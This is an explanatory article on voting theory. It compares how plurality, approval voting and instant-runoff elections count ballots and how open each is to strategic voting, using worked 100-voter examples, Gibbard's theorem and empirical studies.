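# Approval voting, plurality and instant runoff: strategic voting, crowded fields and candidate positions compared

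## How plurality, approval voting and instant runoff count votes

When two candidates run for one office, the obvious rule is to elect the one with more votes. With three or more, two reasonable counting rules can produce different winners from the same voters' opinions. Economists, political scientists, mathematicians and philosophers compare such rules in a field called voting theory. It began in eighteenth-century France, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed over which candidate a divided group ought to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, voting theorists still have not settled the question.

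Three voting rules come up most often in current arguments about how to elect one person. Under **plurality**, also called first past the post, each voter marks one candidate, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under **approval voting**, voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks again wins. Under **instant runoff**, also called ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote or the Hare rule, voters rank the candidates, and officials eliminate the weakest candidate in each round until someone has a majority.

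Much of the English-speaking world uses plurality. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, cites a 2005 count of 47 countries that mainly use it to elect the national legislature or its lower house, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. Australia elects its House of Representatives by instant runoff, and Alaska, Maine and a number of American cities use it for at least some offices. Alaskans adopted instant runoff in 2020 and voted down attempts to repeal it narrowly in 2024 and again in November 2026, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*.

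Approval voting has been used in fewer public elections. Several professional societies elect their officers with it. Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, adopted it by ballot initiative in 2018 for its mayor and city commission, after candidates had won commission seats with small shares of the vote, according to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025). The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) then banned approval voting in the state, along with ranked-choice voting, which was not in use there.

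### Ballots and counts

Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, define a voting procedure by the ballots it allows and the way officials count them. Plurality and approval voting both elect the candidate with the most marks, and differ only in how many marks a voter may make. Instant runoff uses a different type of ballot and a different counting method.

In an instant-runoff count, officials sort the ballots by first choice. If one candidate has more than half, that candidate wins. If not, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots and move each of those ballots to the next person ranked on it who is still in the race. They repeat this until someone has a majority. A ballot that ranks only eliminated candidates drops out of the count, which is known as ballot exhaustion. The winner needs a majority only of the ballots still in the count, and that may be less than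 half of all ballots cast.

With three candidates, instant runoff elects the same winner as an ordinary two-round election, as long as voters keep the same opinions and turn out both times. With four, the winners can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 19 voters: 7 rank the candidates A, B, C, D; 5 rank them B, C, D, A; 4 rank them D, B, C, A; and 3 rank them C, D, A, B. In a two-round election, A and B advance, and A wins 10 to 9. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first and C's 3 ballots pass to D, who moves from third place to a tie with A at 7. B, now last with 5, is eliminated next. B's ballots also pass to D, who beats A 12 to 7.

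The three methods' ballots carry different amounts of information. A plurality ballot names one candidate, an approval ballot names a set of candidates, and an instant-runoff ballot ranks them. With ten candidates, a voter can fill in a plurality ballot in 10 ways, an approval ballot in 1,022 ways (excluding the blank ballot and the one that approves everyone, which don't affect the result), and an instant-runoff ballot with a complete ranking in 3,628,800 ways.

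Approval ballots and rankings record different information, so neither is simply a more detailed version of the other. An approval ballot marking A and B places both above D but doesn't show which of the two the voter prefers. A ranking of A, then B, then D shows that preference, but not whether the voter thinks B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as D. Ranking also requires more judgments from the voter, who may have no real opinion about who should come seventh.

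### Two electorates of 100 voters

The rules give different results in examples small enough to count by hand. In the first, the centre example, the candidates are Left, Centre and Right.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 35 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 13 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 12 | Centre | Right | Left |

Suppose for now that everyone votes according to these preferences. Plurality elects Left, with 40 votes against 35 for Right and 25 for Centre. Under instant runoff, no candidate has a majority of first choices, so Centre, which has the fewest, is eliminated. Thirteen of Centre's ballots transfer to Left and 12 to Right, and Left wins 53 to 47.

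Both rules therefore elect Left. But 60 of the 100 voters, Centre's 25 and all 35 of Right's supporters, would rather have Centre than Left. Centre would also beat Right, 65 to 35. Instant runoff eliminated Centre, a broadly acceptable candidate with few first choices, before counting the second choices of most of the voters who would have settled for Centre. Critics of instant runoff call this a centre squeeze.

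The table does not determine the result under approval voting, because it does not show which candidates each voter would mark. Suppose Centre's supporters mark only Centre, and every Left or Right supporter marks their favourite and possibly Centre. Left then has 40 marks, Right has 35, and Centre has 25 plus one for each Left or Right supporter who also marks Centre. Centre overtakes Left if 16 of those 75 voters do so, which is just over a fifth.

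The result also depends on whether Centre's supporters mark a second choice, although no voter in any of these cases misreports a preference. If all of them do, Left rises to 53 votes, and Centre needs votes from 29 of the other 75 voters to win. Right can win with 47 votes if Centre's 12 right-leaning supporters also mark Right, the 13 left-leaning ones mark only Centre, and few other voters mark Centre. Yet Right would lose to either rival one on one.

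Theorists disagree about whether this is a defect. Brams and Fishburn, leading proponents of approval voting, list published exchanges in which critics such as Richard Niemi and Donald Saari argued that the outcome depends too much on where voters draw the line. Defenders replied that the freedom to draw it makes the result more responsive to what voters think, since voters can't draw it with a single mark or a ranking. Both descriptions fit the centre example. How much the problem matters depends on where real voters draw the line, which a table of rankings doesn't show.

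The second electorate, the split-majority example, has two similar candidates, A and B, and an opponent, D.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | A | B | D |
| 26 | B | A | D |
| 47 | D | (no preference between A and B) | |

Plurality elects D with 47 votes, though 53 voters put D last. Instant runoff eliminates B, whose 26 ballots pass to A, and A wins 53 to 47. Advocates recommend instant runoff for cases like this, where a majority divides its first choices between two similar candidates and still elects one of them.

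That result depends on B's supporters ranking a second choice. A needs at least 21 of their 26 ballots to beat D's 47. If ten of B's supporters ranked only B, their ballots would be exhausted and D would win by 47 to 43 among the remaining 90.

Under approval voting, if every voter marks only a favourite, the result is the same as under plurality and D wins. A beats D once at least 21 of B's 26 supporters also mark A, the same number A needs under instant runoff. B beats D once at least 22 of A's 27 supporters also mark B. If all 53 mark both, A and B tie on 53. A B supporter's mark for A counts immediately and could help A beat B, while a second ranking for A under instant runoff counts only after B is eliminated.

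### Condorcet winners, utility and the spatial model

Judging whether a voting rule chose well requires a standard for the right winner, and voting theorists mostly use two. One is Condorcet's, which compares candidates in pairs. A **Condorcet winner** is a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-person majority vote. In the centre example, this is Centre. In the split-majority example, it is A, who beats D 53 to 47 and beats B 27 to 26 when D's supporters abstain. Plurality instead elects D, who loses to both rivals and is therefore a Condorcet loser. Borda noticed in the 1780s that plurality can elect such a candidate.

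An election may have no Condorcet winner. Brams and Fishburn use the standard example of three voters who rank the candidates, from best to worst, a, b, c; c, a, b; and b, c, a. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so each candidate loses to another. Measures of how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner therefore have to exclude such elections.

The other standard is **voter utility**, a number for how much a voter would value having a given candidate in office. Rankings don't record it. In the centre example, let every voter rate their favourite at 10 and their last choice at 0, and give all second choices the same rating somewhere in between. If second choices are rated 3, Centre has the highest total, 475 against 439 for Left. If they are rated 2, Left has the highest total, 426 against 400, even though Centre still beats Left 60 to 40. The crossover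 is at about 2.4. The candidate with the highest total utility can therefore differ from the Condorcet winner, and choosing between the two standards is a value judgement. Adding up utilities also assumes that one voter's 10 means the same as another's, which many economists dispute.

Nobody observes voters' utilities directly in an ordinary election, so researchers often generate them. They usually use a **spatial model**, which places voters and candidates on a line, or in a space whose dimensions represent different issues, and assumes that each voter prefers nearer candidates. In Green-Armytage's version, a computer draws the positions of voters and candidates at random from a bell-shaped distribution, so researchers can simulate thousands of elections and tally the results under each rule.

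The centre example fits such a model on a single line. Three candidates can be ranked in six orders, and only four of them appear in the table. The two missing orders put Centre last, which no voter would do on a line with Centre in the middle. The split-majority example also fits, with A and B close together and D some way off, as long as D's supporters treat the small gap between A and B as no difference. Real electorates always include some people whose rankings don't fit any line.

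### Sincere ballots, strategic ballots and Gibbard's theorem

All of the counts above assumed **sincere** ballots, which report what voters think of the candidates. **Strategic voting** instead means choosing a ballot for its effect on the result, given how the voter expects others to vote. The usual example is the 2000 US presidential election, in which many people who liked the third-party candidate Ralph Nader best voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore.

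A voter has one sincere ballot under plurality, a mark for their favourite, and one complete sincere ranking under instant runoff. Approval voting can allow more than one sincere ballot. Brams and Fishburn call an approval ballot sincere if, whenever it marks a candidate, it also marks everyone the voter likes better. A voter who prefers A to B to D can therefore sincerely mark A alone, or A and B.

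With two candidates, voters gain nothing under majority voting by misreporting their preferences. The **Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem**, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, shows that this does not carry over to three or more candidates. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each voter, accept any ranking, and always name a single winner. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, then either the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter's ranking always settles the outcome, or there is some set of preferences for which a voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. Instant runoff is a rule of this kind, and so is plurality if one treats it as a ranked ballot on which only the top name counts.

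Approval voting is still open to strategic voting, because the theorem that Gibbard (1973) set out to prove in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* covers more than rankings. Some advocates emphasize that approval ballots are sets of names, so the theorem about rankings does not apply to them directly, and that a voter choosing between marking A alone and marking both A and B is choosing between two honest ballots.

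Gibbard studied what he called game forms, which are procedures without any element of chance in which each person picks an action and the actions together determine an outcome. The actions can be rankings, sets of names, scores out of ten or raised hands. A strategy is dominant for a person if it serves that person's preferences at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that a game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator if every participant has a dominant strategy for every set of preferences they might have. Approval voting has no dictator and can elect any of three candidates, so some voters will have no dominant strategy.

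Under approval voting, a voter's best ballot can depend on how others vote. Suppose a voter prefers B to A to D, and ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first. If the other voters have given A and B 40 marks each and D 30, the voter should mark B but not A, since marking both would create a tie that A wins. If they have instead given D 41 marks, A 40 and B 30, the voter can't elect B and can stop D only by marking A. No ballot is best in both cases, so even an honest voter has to guess how everyone else is voting.

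Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, outlines the proof, which shows why the form of the ballot makes no difference. Suppose a game form has at least three outcomes and gives each person a dominant strategy for every possible order of preference. A machine could then collect people's rankings, look up each person's dominant strategy and play it. This machine is a ranked voting rule under which nobody gains by lying, whatever form the original ballots took.

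The next step is to use the machine to build a collective ranking. To compare two candidates x and y, we move both to the top of every voter's order, keeping each voter's preference between them, and see which one the machine elects. Gibbard showed that the resulting ranking meets every condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem except the ban on dictators. Arrow had already proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of the conditions, so there must be a dictator, who is also a dictator in the original game form. The theorem about ranked ballots follows as a special case, since a ranked rule that nobody could manipulate would be a game form in which honest voting was always a dominant strategy.

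Gibbard's theorem shows that no voting rule can guarantee that voters will never be in a position to manipulate the result, but, as Vlek notes, it doesn't mean that they usually are. A voter needs some idea of how others will vote, and in a large electorate one ballot rarely changes the outcome. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer any of the three rules, since all of them can be manipulated. They could still differ a great deal in how often voters can manipulate them and in the kinds of strategic voting they encourage.

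Gibbard's condition covers every set of preferences a voter might have, but approval voting does give a dominant ballot to voters with very simple ones. Brams and Fishburn prove that if a voter divides the candidates into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each, marking every acceptable candidate is a dominant approval ballot. Under plurality, the same voter may have to guess which of several equally good candidates has the best chance. Approval voting is the only single-round rule with unranked ballots that gives every such voter a dominant ballot. Once a voter sees three levels among the candidates, as A's and B's supporters do in the split-majority example, no rule of this type offers one.

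## Abandoning a favourite: strategic voting under plurality and instant runoff

Under plurality, a voter whose favourite has little chance must choose between voting for that person anyway and voting for the better of the two candidates who could win. Advocates of instant runoff argue that a ranked ballot removes this dilemma. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, quote FairVote, an American group that campaigns for instant runoff, as claiming that it "frees voters from worrying about how others will vote". The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, says in its *Research Hub* that instant runoff "can punish voters for sincerely ranking their favorite candidate in first place". Each claim is true of some elections, so it is more useful to compare how often voters can gain by abandoning a favourite, and how much.

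### The plurality voter's calculation

One vote changes a plurality result only if two candidates are level for first place without it, or one vote apart. The **pivot probability** of two candidates i and j, written p(i,j), is the chance that a single vote decides the contest between them. A purely strategic voter thinks only about these cases, because in all others the ballot makes no difference. As Ogren (2023) and others write the rule, the voter should choose the candidate i with the largest value of

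Σ p(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j)),

where the sum runs over every rival j and u(i) is the voter's utility from having i in office.

Take a supporter of B in the split-majority example who rates B at 10, A at 8 and D at 0. Polls put A somewhat ahead of B. The voter therefore puts the chance of deciding between A and D at 10 in a million, between B and D at 2 in a million, and between A and B at 1 in a million. The totals, in millionths of a point, are:

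| Vote for | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × (8 − 0) + 1 × (8 − 10) | 78 |
| B | 2 × (10 − 0) + 1 × (10 − 8) | 22 |
| D | 10 × (0 − 8) + 2 × (0 − 10) | −100 |

The voter should abandon B for A because A is five times as likely as B to tie with D. This holds even if ties are unlikely, since multiplying all three probabilities by the same number leaves the order of the totals unchanged. If B's chance of tying with D rose above 7.6 in a million and the other two probabilities stayed the same, B would become the better vote.

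Modest differences in support can produce enormous differences in pivot probabilities. Suppose that each of 1,000 voters independently votes for D with probability 47%, for A with probability 30% and for B with probability 23%. A tie for first between A and D is very unlikely, and a tie for first between B and D is more than ten billion times less likely than that. Real voters are much less sure of the shares, which makes the ratio much smaller, but the candidate running second is still the most likely to tie with the leader.

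### Duverger's law and voting equilibria

Every B supporter who moves to A makes B look weaker, which gives other B supporters more reason to move. If this continues, only two candidates are left with a significant number of votes. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger offered this process as one reason why countries that use plurality tend to have two main parties, a tendency now known as **Duverger's law**. He also gave a mechanical reason, which is that plurality converts a third party's votes into few seats regardless of what its voters expect.

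Eggers and Vivyan (2020), in *Who Votes More Strategically?*, report that estimates of how many people vote strategically vary widely, partly because researchers define and measure strategic voting differently. They still interpret the evidence as showing that it is common enough to help explain election results in Britain, Canada and the United States.

In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (1993), Roger Myerson and Robert Weber worked out where the process can settle. In equilibrium, each voter casts the best ballot given the pivot probabilities, and those probabilities are consistent with the result the ballots produce. Consistency requires that a candidate whom voters expect to finish lower has a negligible chance of tying for first compared with one they expect to finish higher.

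The split-majority example has three such equilibria under plurality. In one, all 53 majority voters choose A, who beats D 53 to 47. In another, they all choose B, who also wins 53 to 47. In the third, voters expect A and B to finish level, so neither looks better placed to beat D, the majority stays divided and D wins. Voters' preferences are identical in all three, so a poll, an endorsement or a habit from earlier elections can decide which one occurs. The third is fragile, because any sign that A or B has pulled ahead of the other leads majority voters to switch to the stronger of the two again.

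A theory with multiple equilibria is hard to test because it can fit several results from the same voters. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Group-based Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, get firmer predictions by replacing voters who act alone with "ethical" voters, who follow whatever rule is best for their group. In the paper's first draft, voters either all back their favourites or concentrate on two candidates, and no electorate supports both kinds of equilibrium. Bouton and Ogden also find that voters have stronger incentives to vote sincerely in a two-round election than under plurality.

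### When ranking a favourite first backfires

Instant runoff removes the plurality voter's usual problem when the favourite is a minor candidate. In a primer for the University of Chicago, Eggers and Bouton (2024) imagine a Green candidate with 5% of the vote, behind a Republican on 48% and a Democrat on 47%. Green voters who prefer the Democrat to the Republican lose nothing by ranking the Green first, as long as the Green is certain to finish last.

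Some voters do respond to this incentive. Eggers and Bouton describe an experiment in which researchers asked Americans to vote in a hypothetical version of the 2020 presidential election. Under plurality, 3.75% chose the Green or Libertarian candidate, while 7% put one of the two first with a ranked ballot.

Under instant runoff, voters can gain by abandoning a favourite who would outlast a compromise candidate and then lose. In the centre example, Centre goes out first and Left beats Right, the worst result for Right's 35 supporters. Now suppose that six of them rank Centre first. Centre then has 31 first choices instead of 25, and Right has 29, so Right goes out instead. Right's 29 ballots pass to Centre, who beats Left 60 to 40, and the six get their second choice instead of their last.

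Theorists call this **compromising**, and plurality voters also do it when they desert a minor candidate. Under plurality, supporters of a candidate running third or lower have a reason to compromise. In the centre example, however, Right was running second and reached the final count, so Right's supporters would have to accept in advance that their candidate would lose that count.

The calculation is also harder than under plurality, because the voter has to guess how each possible runner-up would do against the leader as well as who is running second. Suppose that Left is sure to reach the final count, and that Right and Centre are almost level for the other place, which is the one situation where a single ballot matters. A Right supporter rates Right at 10, Centre at 6 and Left at 0. If Right has a 20% chance of beating Left and Centre a 95% chance, helping Right to survive is worth 0.2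 × 10 = 2 points and helping Centre is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, so ranking Centre first is better. If Right's chance against Left is 60%, helping Right is worth 6 points and the sincere ballot is slightly better.

Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election*, cites research identifying both a "lesser evil" incentive and a spoiler effect in real instant-runoff elections to national office.

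### Helping a weak opponent, and non-monotonicity

Another tactic, called **pushover**, is to rank a weak opponent first so that this opponent, rather than a stronger one, faces the voter's favourite in the final count. In a variant of the centre example, 45 voters rank Left first, 28 Centre and 27 Right. Left's and Right's supporters all rank Centre second, and Centre's supporters split their second choices evenly between Left and Right. With sincere ballots, Right is eliminated, its ballots pass to Centre, and Centre beats Left 55 to 45.

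If six of Left's supporters put Right first and Left second, the first choices become 39 for Left, 33 for Right and 28 for Centre. Centre is eliminated, 14 of its ballots transfer to each of the other two candidates, and Left wins 53 to 47.

The tactic would have worked with any number of Left's supporters from two to eight. If ten had tried it, Right would have beaten Left 51 to 49, and Left's supporters would have elected the candidate they liked least. The tactic needs good information and some discipline, since it works only if most of Left's supporters don't join in.

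Under instant runoff, a candidate can lose by gaining supporters, as the same example shows in reverse. Suppose the six ballots with Right first and Left second are honest, so Left is on course to win 53 to 47. Late in the campaign, those six voters warm to Left and rank it first. Left now has 45 first choices instead of 39, but Right drops to 27 and is eliminated instead of Centre, and Left then loses to Centre.

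A voting rule is **monotonic** if raising a candidate on some ballots, with everything else unchanged, can never turn that candidate from a winner into a loser. Plurality and approval voting are monotonic, because an extra mark can only add to a candidate's total. Instant runoff is not, as Gideon Doron and Richard Kronick pointed out in 1977. Dellis and Kröger observe that this makes it harder to find a good ballot, because a voter who wants to help a candidate has to consider ranking that candidate lower as well as higher.

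There is little evidence that voters use pushover. Two-round elections are also open to it, and some commentators suspected it in the French presidential election of 2002. *Majority Runoff Elections* (Bouton and Gratton, 2015) cites two studies by André Blais that looked for strategic voting in surveys of that election and found some, but no pushover. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* (Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters) reports little sign of voters helping weak opponents in Brazil's 2018 presidential election.

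### How much voters stand to gain

Examples can show that an incentive to vote strategically is possible under either rule, but not how large it usually is. *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting* (Eggers and Nowacki, 2024) estimates its size from 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 voters. For each voter, the paper compares the sincere ballot with the ballot that has the highest expected utility under plurality and under instant runoff. It measures each rule's susceptibility to strategic voting by the average gain from casting the better ballot.

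They repeated the calculation with different assumptions about how accurately voters could predict the result and how many other voters voted strategically. They say no one had previously measured susceptibility while allowing for voters' uncertainty on election day.

When voters had fairly precise beliefs and strategic voting was not widespread, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times larger under plurality than under instant runoff. The gap widened when beliefs were vaguer and more people voted strategically. It remained when Eggers and Nowacki let the voting rule affect people's preferences or the number of parties competing.

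They got a different result when they measured the share of voters who could gain anything by voting strategically. When voters had precise beliefs and everyone else voted sincerely, that share was higher on average under instant runoff than under plurality, and much higher for some preference patterns, though each voter gained less. These opportunities tended to disappear when beliefs were less precise or other people voted more strategically.

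The two 100-voter examples suggest why. Under plurality, each supporter who leaves B gives the others more reason to leave. Under instant runoff, the incentive tends to shrink as more voters act on it. Once a dozen Right supporters have ranked Centre first, Centre is in little danger of early elimination, and the remaining Right supporters gain nothing by following. Vague beliefs about how others will vote also weaken the instant-runoff tactic more, because it fails if the voter misjudges any one of several contests.

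These results count against part of what each side claims. Under instant runoff, voters still have reason to consider how others will vote, at least if they are well informed and want the best result they can get. But the Center for Election Science also argues that voters' exaggeration makes instant runoff behave much like plurality, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold difference in the average gain from strategic voting. The group could reply that voters exaggerate out of habit, whether or not it helps them, and calculations of incentives can't settle whether they do.

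Baltz's results seem at first to challenge those of Eggers and Nowacki. He derived a formula for the probability that one ballot changes the winner of an instant-runoff election with any number of candidates, whereas earlier formulas covered only three or four. He distinguishes direct pivotality, where ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, from indirect pivotality, where ranking one candidate makes another win.

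His example of the indirect kind uses invented votes and the names from Alaska's 2022 US House race. Chris Bye and Nick Begich have 30,000 first choices each, Sarah Palin has 60,000 and Mary Peltola 120,000. Bye loses every tie and Palin wins every tie, so Bye is eliminated first and Palin is eventually elected. If Bye gets one more ballot, Begich is eliminated first instead and his 30,000 ballots pass to Bye, who then leads Palin by 60,001 to 60,000. Palin is eliminated next, her ballots pass to Peltola, and Peltola wins.

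In simulations with two simple types of electorate, Baltz found that pivot probabilities, the chances that a single vote changes the result, were similar under plurality and instant runoff. He suggested that the two rules may offer similar opportunities for strategic voting. But he compared casting a ballot with abstaining, so most of the pivotal ballots he counted may have been sincere. Eggers and Nowacki used electorates based on surveys and compared the best ballot with the sincere one, which comes closer to measuring the temptation to abandon a favourite. The two findings are compatible, since a vote may be about as likely to matter under either rule while a voter gains less by misreporting preferences under instant runoff.

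### Rules of thumb in the laboratory

Some defenders of instant runoff accept that voters can gain by voting strategically, but argue that the calculations are so hard that people will give up and rank the candidates honestly. Dellis and Kröger designed a laboratory experiment to test both parts of this argument.

Each participant voted alongside computerised voters, whose ballots they could see before choosing. They therefore had to work out only their best reply, without predicting how others would vote. Participants voted under instant runoff and also under the Borda count, where a candidate scores one point for each rival ranked below them on a ballot. Both rules use the same ballot, but strategic voting is much simpler under Borda. Some elections had three candidates and others four. Participants first had to pass a comprehension test, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain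 their choices. They saw each set of computerised ballots twice in a row and learned the result after each vote, which gave them a chance to improve.

The results supported the first half of the argument. Participants cast the best available ballot less often under instant runoff than under Borda, and less often with four candidates than with three. Practice and extra thinking time helped them under Borda, but not under instant runoff.

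Sincere ballots were more common under instant runoff than under Borda, but they made up only a small part of the instant-runoff votes. Participants more often used rules of thumb. One, which Dellis and Kröger call Lifting, is to swap one's top two candidates, and participants used it more under instant runoff than under Borda. Another, Conforming, is to submit a ballot like those of the computerised voters, and it was equally common under both voting systems.

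Lifting produces the same ballot as compromising, but these participants often lifted candidates without working out whether it would help, and it cost them money. They earned less under instant runoff than under Borda, and more than half of the difference came from how they voted rather than from the counting rules. They would have earned more in the instant-runoff elections if they had submitted the ballots they cast under Borda.

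This gives some support to the Center for Election Science's point about habitual exaggeration. It doesn't show that voters abandon their favourites more often under instant runoff than under plurality, because the experiment did not include plurality. Participants also saw everyone else's ballots first, unlike voters at a polling station, and this may have encouraged them to look for something cleverer than an honest ranking. Simmons and Waterbury (2024) reached a related conclusion from a survey experiment where ranked ballots seemed to leave people less certain how to choose and produced voters who appeared "neither sincere nor strategic".

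### Evidence from two-round elections

Direct comparisons of plurality and instant runoff in real elections are scarce, so researchers often study the two-round system as a close substitute for instant runoff. In a theoretical comparison, Niou (2001) found that voters need to vote strategically more often under plurality than under a runoff. Eggers and Bouton consider studies of Italian and Brazilian city elections credible evidence that runoffs reduce strategic voting.

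Surveys of presidential elections suggest the opposite. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (Aguirre Fernández, *International Political Science Review*, December 2025) compares the two systems. A 2023 conference version used surveys of 74,063 respondents from 51 elections in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021. Voters deserted weak candidates no less in the first round of a runoff election than under plurality, and possibly more.

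*Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from an experiment with a divided majority, much like the one that splits between A and B. Participants concentrated their votes to a similar degree under plurality and the runoff, even when sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff. The researchers concluded that part of people's urge to coordinate is not rational.

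There are two reasons not to apply the survey result directly to instant runoff. The first is that surveys can make voters look strategic when they dislike small parties for other reasons. *Strategic voting or confounding?* (Eggers, Li and Rubenson, 2026) examined similar research that had found as much desertion of small parties under proportional representation as under plurality. It applied the same method to party identification, which voters have no strategic reason to change, and the method wrongly detected strategic behaviour there too. The paper did not test runoff elections, but the same weakness could easily affect those comparisons.

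The second reason is that a first-round vote in a two-round election does not transfer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's 19-voter example, A wins the two-round election when C's three supporters vote for C. If they had voted for D, their second choice, D would have reached the runoff and beaten A 12 to 7. Under instant runoff D wins anyway, because their ballots transfer to D when C is eliminated. Two-round voters therefore have a good reason to desert minor candidates, one that instant-runoff voters often lack, so a high rate of desertion in two-round elections doesn't imply a high rate under instant runoff.

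### Strategy and exhausted ballots in 110 ranked elections

*Optimal Strategies in Ranked-Choice Voting* (Deshpande et al., 2024) presents algorithms that find the smallest number of extra ballots a candidate would need to win, and which candidate those ballots should rank first. In the pushover example, where Left has 45 first choices, Left needs 11 extra ballots if they rank Left first but only two if they rank Right first. The paper also applies the method to ranked polling for the 2024 Republican presidential primary, where several candidates would have done best with extra ballots that ranked someone else first.

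*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) extends the method to ballots cast in real elections: 54 of New York City's Democratic primaries in 2021, 52 statewide elections in Alaska in 2024, and four multi-winner city council races in Portland in 2024. In all 110, any candidate who could have won with extra ballots amounting to less than 20% of the vote would have needed the fewest if those ballots were for themselves. The opportunities to boost a rival found in the Republican polling did not appear in these elections.

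That is good evidence against pushover as a practical concern, but it has almost no bearing on compromising. In the centre example, Centre could win with as few as 11 extra ballots, all ranking Centre first. In the study, this would count as ordinary self-support, although Right's supporters would still gain by abandoning Right. The study's finding about the order of elimination has the same limitation. In 104 of the 106 single-winner elections, officials eliminated candidates in order of how far they were from winning, furthest first. The centre example also fits this pattern, since Right needs only seven extra ballots to win and Centre needs 11.

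The study also tested whether exhausted ballots had changed any results. These ballots can easily outnumber the winning margin. In New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, where voters could rank at most five candidates, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 404,513 votes to 397,316, and 140,202 ballots had dropped out by the last round. If all those voters had ranked a finalist, Garcia would have needed just under 53% of them to win.

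The researchers filled in the missing rankings using several models of what the voters might have preferred. In 107 of the 110 elections, completing the ballots was very unlikely to change the outcome. This estimate depends on the models, because nobody knows how the voters would have ranked the remaining candidates, or whether they had any preference among them.

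## Choosing how many to approve: strategic voting under approval voting

Under approval voting, nobody has to abandon a favourite. Approving the favourite adds one to that candidate's total without changing the others, so it can help that candidate win and can never cause them to lose. Voters can approve any number of candidates, so those who expect their favourite to lose can also approve a stronger candidate.

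It is hard for voters to decide how many candidates to approve, because each further approval helps a less-liked candidate against everyone, including the favourite. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, argued that having several sincere ballots to choose from "almost begs voters to behave strategically". Depending on how many candidates each voter approves, approval voting can elect different candidates from the same preferences, including the winners under plurality, instant runoff and Condorcet methods, according to Brams and Sanver (2005) in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*.

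### Ballots a voter can rule out

*Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978) works out which ballots a voter can discard without knowing anything about the other voters. One ballot dominates another if its result is at least as good for the voter however everyone else votes, and better in at least one case. A ballot is **admissible** if the rule allows it and no other allowed ballot dominates it.

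Under approval voting, the admissible ballots are exactly those that mark all of the voter's top choices and none of the bottom ones. Suppose a voter prefers A to B to C. Marking B alone is inadmissible, because marking A and B is never worse and is better whenever A and B would otherwise tie for first. Marking C can only help the voter's last choice. That leaves two ballots, A alone or A and B. Under plurality, a vote for anyone except the voter's last choice is admissible, including a vote for B.

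The result assumes that the voter cares about who wins and about nothing else, such as the size of the margin. The voter must also rank a tie between two candidates below an outright win for the one they prefer and above an outright win for the other. Brams and Fishburn make a similar assumption about larger ties, but they admit that it can fail if a tie leads to another round, because a voter might prefer a weaker set of finalists that sets up a better final. The theorem therefore fits elections that approval voting settles in one round.

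With three candidates, every admissible ballot is also sincere. Brams and Fishburn prove that this is true whenever a voter sorts the candidates into at most three levels of preference, and that approval voting is the only single-round rule with unranked ballots for which it is always true in such cases.

With four levels of preference, a voter's best ballot may be insincere. A voter who prefers A to B to C to D has four admissible ballots: A, AB, AC and ABC. The ballot AC is insincere because it skips B. Suppose that some of the other voters mark A and B and the rest mark C and D. A and B are then tied, as are C and D, but our voter doesn't know which pair is ahead and expects the gap to be more than one vote. If A and B are ahead, marking A and not B elects A. If C and D are ahead, marking C and not D elects C and keeps out D, the voter's last choice. AC is the only admissible ballot that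 does both.

Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, gives a condition that rules out such ballots. If one candidate is twice as likely as another to be in a close race with some third candidate, the same ratio must hold for every other third candidate. The four-candidate example violates this badly, since B can be in a close race with A but not with D. Real elections are probably much closer to meeting Weber's condition than to splitting into two separate contests, so a voter's practical problem is deciding how far down an honest ranking to approve.

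### The approval threshold

Suppose a voter is deciding whether to mark candidate i. The mark matters only if i is in a close race for first place with some rival j. The chance of that is the pivot probability p(i,j), and the mark then moves the result from j towards i, which is worth u(i) − u(j). Adding up the possible rivals, the voter should mark i if

Σ p(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j)) > 0.

A plurality voter computes the same sum but can mark only the candidate with the largest total. The B supporter who deserted B for A under plurality had positive totals for both, and so would mark both under approval voting. (The formula ignores three-way ties, which are very rare in a large electorate.)

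The favourite's total is always positive, because u(i) − u(j) is positive for every rival, and the last choice's total is always negative. For the candidates in between, the sign depends on the probabilities.

A voter who knows nothing about the other voters might treat every pair of candidates as equally likely to be in a close race. With k candidates and a common probability p, the total for candidate i is then p × k × (u(i) − average utility), so the voter should approve every candidate with above-average utility. For example, a voter who rates three candidates 10, 6 and 0 has an average of 5.33 and approves the first two. Weber treats this as sincere voting and thinks it suits elections such as those for officers of a professional society, where members have few clues about how others will vote.

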